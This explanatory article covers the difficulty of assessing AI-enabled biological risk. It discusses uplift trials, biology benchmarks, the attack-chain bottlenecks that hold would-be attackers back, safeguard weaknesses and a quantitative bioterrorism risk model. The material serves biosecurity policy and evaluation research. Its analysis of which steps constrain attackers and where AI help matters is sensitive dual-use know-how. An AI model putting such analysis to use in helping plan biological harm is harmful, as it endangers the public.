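# Why the biological risks of AI are hard to assess

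## What does it mean to assess the biological risk of AI?

AI-enabled biological risk is the extent to which AI makes biological harm, whether deliberate or accidental, more likely or more severe. Deliberate harm mostly means the use of a biological weapon, a pathogen or toxin that someone releases to cause illness or death. Accidental harm could come, for example, from a careless experimenter who uses an AI system to attempt work beyond their competence. Assessing this risk means judging how much a particular AI system adds to it. AI companies, governments and independent researchers now attempt this, usually around the release of a new model.

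Biological risk is hard to assess partly because much of biology is "dual use", meaning that the same knowledge can serve medicine or harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that information useful for making a weapon is also useful for making an antidote or a vaccine. A developer that wants its models to speed up drug discovery will therefore end up with models that have some potential for misuse, and assessing the risk means estimating how much.

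### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Two kinds of AI system matter here. Language models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are general-purpose systems that learn mainly from text. Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design biological structures. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes, is probably the best known biological AI model.

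Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models and biological design tools (his name for biological models that help design proteins or organisms) raise different worries. Language models could lower barriers, letting more people attempt what only a few can do now. Biological design tools could raise the ceiling, letting the most skilled groups do more harm than before. If both develop together, the higher ceiling also comes within reach of more people. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time, and he did not think the division was clean, because design tools might also lower barriers if their designs came to work without laboratory testing.

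Experts at a June 2025 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), still framed the problem in these two ways. The distinction determines whom an assessment should test. Concern about wider access calls for a study of novices with a chatbot, while concern about the ceiling calls for a study of specialists with a design tool. A reassuring result from one study is only weak evidence about the other concern.

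For now, the specialised tools are hard for outsiders to use. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database and understood little of the results. This may change, because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can already operate some biological tools for a user who types in plain English. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little research on how much this widens access. It also describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly brings in people with little prior knowledge.

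### Capability, uplift, risk and residual risk

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating four different quantities as one. A harmless example helps to distinguish them. A student is growing an ordinary strain of yeast, and the culture keeps dying. She describes the problem to a language model that is good at laboratory troubleshooting, and it lists the likely causes and suggests what to check first.

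*Capability* is what the model can do. A tester can measure it by asking the model a few hundred troubleshooting questions and marking the answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, built such a test for virology, and recent models score well above individual specialists on it. These tests don't involve anyone doing laboratory work with the model's help.

*Uplift* is how much better people perform with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Suppose that 40 of 100 students with a search engine rescue their failing cultures, and 55 of another 100 do so with both a search engine and the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Even a very capable model can provide no uplift if the search engine finds the same answer, the student describes the problem badly, or the cause is clumsy handling that written advice can't fix.

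Studies of how much AI helps people with biology have found different results for different tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found large gains for novices on biology problems solved at a computer. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that a trial in a wet lab, where people do physical experiments, found no significant gain. These results are compatible, because advice that improves a written answer may not make a failing experiment work.

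Bengio and colleagues use a definition of *risk* that combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The student's yeast poses almost no risk, however large the uplift. To get from uplift to risk, an assessor has to consider users who mean harm or are careless with a dangerous organism. The assessor then has to ask how many such people there are, whether poor troubleshooting or something else stops them, and how much damage would follow if they succeeded.

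If *N* people make an attempt, each with a chance *p* of success, and a success does harm *H* on average, then the expected harm is roughly *N* × *p* × *H*. The AI-enabled part is this product with AI minus the product without it. An uplift trial gives evidence about *p*, and usually about only part of it. AI could also change *N*. Sandbrink pointed out that more people may attempt a laboratory feat if AI assistants make it look achievable.

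*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards. The developer of the troubleshooting model might train it to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that blocks certain answers, vet the people who want its most advanced features and watch accounts for suspicious behaviour. These safeguards should block a question about growing a dangerous pathogen but allow the yeast question. The residual risk depends on how often the safeguards fail and whether someone who is refused can get the same help elsewhere. They might turn to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove.

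According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers fund, many biological tests take place after a model is trained but before its safeguards are in place. A worrying score from such a test may therefore describe a version of the model that the public never uses. But this offers little reassurance without evidence that the safeguards work, and they did little to stop the novices in the computer-based study.

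### From intent to release

The steps from a wish to do harm to an actual outbreak are, in general terms, intent, planning, acquiring materials and equipment, production, and release. Analysts divide these steps differently. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which describes an early uplift trial from 2024, has five stages, and the Frontier Model Forum has six. Both lists begin with ideation, which means forming a plan, and leave out intent, presumably because a test of a model cannot measure it.

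Yet intent may be the scarcest of the things a biological attack requires. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Many people have the skill, but almost none of them want to use it this way. The fear is that language models will supply skill to people who already have the intent, and the record of trained biologists is only partly reassuring about that different group.

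The later links have different requirements. Planning takes knowledge, and a language model can supply plenty of it. Acquisition takes money and a willing supplier. Production takes equipment, hands-on skill and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. Much of that skill and ability is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people usually learn by doing.

Sandbrink separates several kinds of tacit knowledge, and AI is unlikely to affect them equally. One kind is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette. A chatbot can do little to help with this, though laboratory robots might one day reduce the need for it. Another kind consists of small adjustments to a procedure that could be written down but haven't been. A third comes from combining specialisms that one person rarely has. An AI assistant might well help with these last two.

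Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, failed at two different steps in the chain. It failed to produce a working biological weapon, even though the scientist who led its biological work had a doctorate in virology and relevant written protocols. The cult did produce sarin, a chemical agent, but bungled the release. People died, but far fewer than might have. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult had never worked out where and how to release the agent.

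Suppose that someone who already intends a biological attack must complete four independent steps (planning, acquisition, production and release), with an even chance of success at each. The chance of completing all four is about 6 per cent. An AI system that guaranteed success at planning would double that chance. Now suppose instead that production succeeds only one time in a hundred. Perfect help with the other three steps would raise the overall chance eightfold, but only to 1 per cent. So an assessor needs to know which step holds people back, and cannot learn this by testing only one step.

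Real links are not independent, which is a reason not to be complacent. A well-funded group will probably do better than average at several of them, a patient one can try again after a failure, and a model that helps with planning may also help with acquisition. Tests also cover the chain unevenly. Most concern the design and production of a pathogen, and Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood.

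### Who does the assessing, and with what

Developers do much of the testing of their own products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their models' biological abilities and also run the access controls and account monitoring meant to limit misuse, as The Irish Times describes.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models that they did not build. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Under their former names, the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has a different job. Its first task is to use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

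Outside government, non-profits do much of the assessment. SecureBio writes tests that developers use. RAND, an American research organisation, has run its own exercises on AI and biological attacks since the early days of the field. Few people have the right expertise, and they move between organisations. Steph Guerra, who speaks for RAND's biosecurity work in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), previously built up the US government's capacity at NIST to test AI models for national security weaknesses.

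These bodies draw on four main types of test:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model, and its purpose is to compare models and to follow capability over time.
- In an expert red-team exercise, specialists play the part of someone bent on misuse and question a model freely, in order to find dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss.
- An uplift trial compares people who have the AI with a control group who do not, in order to measure what the AI adds to human performance.
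- A safeguard test checks how much harmful help still gets through once refusals, filters and other protections are in place.

To get a figure for risk from any of these, an assessor also needs a threat model, which states who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help them.

### The international judgement, and three obstacles

The nearest thing to a shared international view comes from Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They state firmly that general-purpose AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions, and that these systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of relevant knowledge. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out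 that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues are more tentative about uplift in the real world, for which they call the evidence mixed.

Bengio and colleagues say only that substantial uncertainty remains about the overall level of risk, much of it concerning material barriers. Some experts think a novice would still find it very difficult to get equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Bengio and colleagues report this view without adopting it, and say it is hard to tell how much such barriers still constrain people. A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was more definite, and described substantial expertise and resources as barriers that "remain necessary". The change looks like a loss of confidence, since nobody had shown in the meantime that the barriers had fallen.

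The 2026 judgement is based on evidence published before December 2025, and opinion has moved since. In September 2026 Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, told The Irish Times that he expected a serious shock involving AI and biology, possibly a real attack, within a year. His forecast relies on that year's alarms over AI and hacking, so it is better evidence of how worried specialists have become than of what the models can do in biology.

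Three obstacles make the uncertainty hard to reduce. One is that researchers can only measure the risk indirectly. Laws, treaties and ordinary caution prevent them from testing whether AI helps people make a weapon, so they test whether it helps with harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to infer the weapons risk from the results.

Biological risk is also hard to assess because AI changes quickly. At a roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists, one participant observed that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

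The remaining obstacle is that much of the evidence is not public. Developers keep much of what they know about their models' internal test results and what went wrong during development to themselves, partly for commercial reasons. Other evidence is secret because governments have classified it or because it is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published.

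## What do current tests measure, and what do they miss?

Benchmarks are the most common biological tests of AI models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their testing. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Three sets of questions came up most often, and a high score means something different on each.

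### Three sets of questions

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. One purpose was to test "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and researchers still use it for this. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, reports accuracy on both WMDP and a general-knowledge test to check that unlearning removes the hazardous knowledge and little else. Ho and Berg thought that many of the questions resembled a science quiz. A high score shows that a model knows the textbook material, but not that it could help anyone in a laboratory.

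ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science. The designers took published laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), planted errors in them and asked models to find the errors. This tests whether a model can reason about a written procedure. But Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make in the lab, and they point out that a real user could look up the correct protocol.

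SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is harder and probably more relevant. Its 322 questions are about fixing problems in virology experiments, and many include an image. SecureBio tried to write questions that draw on tacit knowledge and nobody can answer by searching the internet.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers get the mark only if they select every true statement and no false ones. A blind guess would be right one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. This strict marking helps to explain why three dozen experts averaged only 22 per cent, even on questions from their own specialities. Recent models score between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times.

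*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* explains that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. So the test shows that a model can give a better answer in writing than a specialist can in half an hour. A specialist who had the failed experiment on the bench and a week to try things might do much better.

### From answers to finished work

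AI agents can run software and search the web as well as answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have these tools. Its tasks include designing DNA, writing code for a laboratory robot, and solving a dual-use problem related to the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A computer marks the results against fixed criteria.

Liu and colleagues report that all eight models they tested beat the median human expert on every task. However, three of the models refused every version of the dual-use problem, so the claim can't really apply to them on that problem.

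The human scores are also hard to interpret. Between 9 and 13 experts attempted each task, with a limit of five hours and a flat fee of 200 dollars, which gave them little reason to use all the time. Their average scores ranged from 20 to 33 per cent. Some lost marks because of programming errors rather than mistakes in biology, so the models may have scored higher partly because they were better at coding.

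Liu and colleagues then tried the robot task in a real laboratory. An OpenAI model called o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions for joining pieces of DNA, and a person loaded them and passed back any error messages. All three attempts worked. These results are good evidence that the skill carries over from computer to laboratory, at least for one routine procedure with a commercial kit. The models did worst on the dual-use problem, which has no published method.

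Agents also struggle with open-ended judgement in other tests. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a company benchmark unrelated to LAB-Bench, tests agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. Agents received the laboratory's records up to the point of decision and had to propose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 40 per cent of the marking criteria. The criteria come from what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent with a different but sensible plan could lose marks.

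OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because older benchmarks rely on charts and images from scientific papers, which may leave out the failures and ambiguous results of ordinary laboratory work.

### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

Ho and Berg point out that a low score on a biology benchmark is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to give much help with making a weapon, which is far harder. But after a high score, the model could still turn out to help a lot or hardly at all, because the questions leave out most of what the user would have to do.

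Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model would seriously help a novice. Suppose also that a model that could do so would pass a certain benchmark 95 per cent of the time, and that a model of no practical help would still pass 60 per cent of the time because it was trained on the same texts. If the new model fails, the assessor's estimate should drop from 10 per cent to just over 1 per cent. If it passes, the estimate should rise only to 15 per cent.

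A low score is reassuring only if the testers elicited the best performance the model was capable of. Suppose careless testing makes the dangerous kind of model fail half the time and the harmless kind fail 60 per cent of the time. A fail should then lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only to about 8 per cent. Reilly and colleagues found a real case of hidden ability. Their agents rarely chose the right next experiment, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, though a novice probably couldn't.

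Developers could once help to rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, according to one of the people behind the largest laboratory trial so far (METR, 2026). Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so developers need another kind of evidence.

### Six trials with people

Uplift trials include the human user, whom benchmarks leave out. RAND and OpenAI ran two early trials, both from 2024, in which people wrote plans or answers about biological threats. Two trials from 2026 also involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested novices. Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates and reported the results in the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards.

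Only two of the six trials put people in a wet lab. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial run for Active Site, a non-profit.

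| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, against internet alone | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 experts, students and novices | Attack plans on paper | Slightly lower scores with one model, slightly higher with another | Not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers about biological threats | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students | Not significant |
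| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Making bacteria produce a harmless protein | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt, against 1 of 5 | Too small to test |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems at a computer | Accuracy of over 17 per cent, against about 5 | Odds ratio 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory steps in producing a harmless virus | 4 of 77 completed the core tasks, against 5 of 76 | Risk ratio 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
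| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Written plans | Average score of 0.64, against 0.37 | Significant |

The 2024 trials are mainly of historical interest because they tested models of roughly the GPT-4 generation, and RAND's participants used public versions that sometimes refused to answer. Even the plans that people made with AI had serious flaws. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from late 2024, concluded that the available science did not support the popular concerns, which was a fair reading at the time. OpenAI's trial is still interesting because experts seemed to gain more from the model than students did. The difference may be chance, but it goes against the idea that AI mostly helps beginners.

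Zhang, Knight and colleagues report much more striking results. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, above the experts' average. Novices with only the internet scored 5 per cent, close to what guessing would achieve on the shortest questions.

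An early objection to concern about AI was that a chatbot could only repeat what a search engine would find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who co-wrote the study, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting an assembled answer and finding the pieces yourself. The control group's 5 per cent score supports him, at least for written problems, because that group had the whole internet and up to several hours.

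One weakness of the study is that its many short-question answers came from only ten people, none with a scientific background, who switched between working with AI and without it. AI also made no clear difference on one long virology task, perhaps because every participant received the key scientific paper at the start. On several tests, a model did better alone than with a novice using it, so unskilled users may be unable to draw on much of what a model can do. On a molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent.

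Anthropic's trial suggests that AI helps trained biologists too. Participants wrote clearly better plans with AI, although assessors did not judge even the best plan fully viable. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders cannot check everything about how it ran the trial. The trial also assessed only written plans, not whether participants could carry them out.

### Two trials at the bench

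Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience a standard procedure to carry out over three days, some of them with help from OpenAI's o1 model. The group with AI did better at the first attempt, but if AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded, compared with three without. A chemical test then detected the finished protein in samples from three people with AI and two without. Staff also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI.

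The pilot was more useful for what the researchers observed. When they tried out an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and speech, it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that trials like theirs should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the trials will usually be too small.

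Hong and colleagues did aim for statistical significance. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to AI. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The AI group could choose among the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

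The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

### What four successes against five can show

The result is weak evidence that AI did not help, because the AI group would have come out ahead if two more people in it had succeeded.

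The risk ratio of 0.79 is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, as in the internet group, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. "No significant difference" means chance could explain the gap between the groups. To claim that AI had no important effect, researchers would need a narrow interval close to 1.

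How narrow the interval is depends largely on how many people take part. The chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real, is its statistical power, and researchers usually want at least 80 per cent. Suppose that AI doubled the rate of success from 5 to 10 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

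Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The constant *a* is 1.96 for the usual 5 per cent significance level, and *b* is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. With these numbers:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The trial would need about 430 people in each group, or 860 in all, more than five times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and so needs fewer people, but it would still need about 340 in each group.

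The tasks were much harder than expected, and the researchers had not planned for so few successes. They had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish, a gap wide enough to detect with about 75 people per group. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent for the two groups.

Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6 per cent, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because a true success rate of 27 or 40 per cent with AI is well outside the range that fits the data.

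Other results point to a modest benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps across all the tasks, and more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, and they chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

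Choosing the task for another trial is difficult. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that very few people can complete without AI, because AI can't raise the success rate much on a task that most people can do anyway. But if hardly anyone succeeds even with AI, a problem Hong and colleagues encountered, there are too few successes to compare. Scoring each step separately, which both teams favour, partly solves this problem.

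### Why the novices failed

The success rates may have been low because novices have clumsy hands or because the chatbots gave them bad advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the Active Site trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a joint reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, tested these explanations against the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks. It concentrates on a task that began at a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, and a method for joining them, before they did any laboratory work.

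Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, according to the notebooks. Twelve of them finished the task, a success rate of 41 per cent. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. That count implied a success rate about half as high, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

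Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in a laboratory. The 41 per cent could also be too high, because people who chose the right materials may have been more capable in other ways.

The participants' habits may also have held them back. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might have helped the model identify the problem. But Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

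### Skilled hands

Sceptics argue that current tests miss what matters most, the hands-on skill to carry out a protocol. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, observes that written protocols for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades, but that people lack the skill to carry them out. They learn it by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. Even moving a small amount of liquid with a pipette depends on the pipette's angle, the speed and the thickness of the liquid, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right.

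A common reply is that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, which fits Sandbrink's distinctions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers some of the know-how researchers use to diagnose failed experiments, and models do well on it. Ho and Berg also note that virologists do not seem to consider physical skill a much greater obstacle than the others.

The Active Site trial partly supports each side. The designers expected novices to find growing cells difficult because it relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or any AI. The popularity of YouTube suggests that watching a demonstration can replace some of the apprenticeship that Olvera describes. However, very few people in either group completed all the core tasks. The reanalysis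 shows that bad advice accounts for part of this, but most of those who used the right materials and method still failed.

### Laboratories and materials

The other main objection concerns access to laboratories and materials. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that suitable laboratories are expensive to set up and run, and hard to acquire without attracting notice. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* also lists facilities and materials among the hurdles. It notes that the Active Site participants worked with a virus simpler than influenza and did not have to release anything.

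A trial can overstate uplift by removing obstacles that attackers would face. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and let participants tackle them separately. Suppose AI raised the success rate in such a laboratory by 10 percentage points, but only one would-be attacker in a hundred had access to one. Across all would-be attackers, the gain would be 0.1 percentage points. However, AI might also help some of them find equipment, which a trial that supplies everything cannot detect.

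A trial can just as easily understate uplift. The Active Site participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about four working weeks, and could not study the tasks at home. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, a weak motive compared with that of someone prepared to spend years on an attack. Many were still learning how to use AI well, and the models they used dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. METR adds that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, long after a trial of the model alone has ended.

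It is hard to say whether the tests overstate or understate the risk on balance, and the answer depends partly on the threat model. Assuming access to an equipped laboratory is unrealistic for a lone amateur but reasonable for someone who already works in one.

### The people nobody has tested at the bench

Plenty of people already have access to a laboratory, as those who worry about AI often point out in answer to the infrastructure objection. Most of these people also have scientific training, so it matters how much AI helps experienced people with physical experiments. No published trial appears to have tested this. The OpenAI and Anthropic trials included experts but used written tasks rather than lab work, and both wet-lab trials used novices.

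METR gives several reasons for the gap. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when they are trying to do something new, and research that could have dangerous uses needs closer supervision. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, though METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

Experts may gain more from AI than novices do. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, so the plausible mistakes that misled novices might hinder them less. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that specialists may also use AI to work in neighbouring fields where they lack knowledge.

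But experts also have less to learn, and the indirect evidence does not show that AI has a large effect on their laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere. That report covers ordinary scientific work and cannot replace a controlled trial.

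## How are test results turned into an estimate of risk?

Even a perfect trial of experts at the bench would only give a success rate. To turn that into an estimate of risk, an assessor has to combine it with quantities that no AI test measures. The earlier formula for expected harm started from *N*, the number of people who make an attempt. It helps to split that number in two:

expected harm per year = *A* × *r* × *p* × *H*

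Here *A* is the number of people with the means to make an attempt, and *r* is the chance that each of them tries in a given year. As before, *p* is the chance of success and *H* is the average harm.

Benchmarks and uplift trials mostly help estimate *p*. They don't measure *A*, because it depends on how many people have the education and money, or *r*, because volunteers in a trial have no wish to hurt anyone. *H* depends on the pathogen and on how well health services respond, so a test of whether AI can help design a more dangerous pathogen would help estimate it, but a test of laboratory troubleshooting would not.

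### One model, step by step

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through the whole calculation for a single threat, in which one to five people make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The report, written for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, leaves out states, larger groups and agents such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti regards the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

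The model has six inputs. Four of them differ between people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. These are the central estimates without any further help from AI:

| Input | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
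| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| Could also overcome the practical obstacles outside one | 65 per cent | 26 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

The numbers of people are the most reliable of these. Righetti started with American degree statistics, scaled them up to cover the world, and excluded people who could not afford the equipment.

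Laboratory success is much less certain. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. Success also depends on how long people keep trying. He estimates that roughly half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time required, so only about 8 per cent of those who put in a month would last a year. AI would therefore have to help novices succeed within three to six months to raise their overall success rate by much.

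For the practical obstacles, he looked for comparable undertakings. Terrorists who sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons obtained them in about 20 per cent of the most relevant recorded cases. Of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War, two injured their target. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded. These comparisons give success rates from 6 to 78 per cent, and choosing between them is a matter of judgement. (The summary tables in the report label this input as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

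The chance that someone tries is even harder to estimate. About two comparable cases in 30 years would imply 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Plots against American presidents occur at nearly ten times that rate. Some surveyed experts gave figures as high as 100 per million, which Righetti found so implausible that he suspected they had misread the question.

The last two inputs are the same for everyone. He puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at about 20 per cent, based partly on private conversations, and explains this figure only briefly because the details are sensitive. He uses a figure of 2.5 million deaths in an epidemic, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, based on the history of natural outbreaks.

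Multiplying the central estimates gives about 100,000 people who could carry out such an attack, about one attack every 130 years, and a 0.15 per cent annual chance of an epidemic. To account for the uncertainty in each input, Righetti also ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every input from its plausible range. The simulations gave the same 0.15 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent.

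The simulations also gave a median of 2,000 deaths a year, with an interval from 146 to 35,000. He calls these "expected deaths", but expected harm normally means the average, which a few very bad simulations pull above the median. If the results roughly follow a log-normal curve, as is common when uncertain numbers are multiplied together, an interval this wide implies an average of about 8,000.

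### What AI adds in the model

Righetti then imagines a future AI system with two test results. In a trial, it enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In a planning exercise, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The Active Site trial found nothing like the first result, although it used a different virus and gave people less time.

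In the simulations, when both results are included and no new safeguards are added, the number of people who could carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, and deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about 100 billion dollars, using the amount that American agencies assign to a life in cost-benefit analysis.

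Only part of this increase follows from the imagined trial. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of biologists with doctorates, raises the rate for people without a science degree to 1 per cent, and makes graduates and others twice as likely to try because success looks easier. His central estimates give an annual risk of 1.1 per cent with the last assumption and about 0.7 per cent without it. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from a guess about motives that neither imagined test would check.

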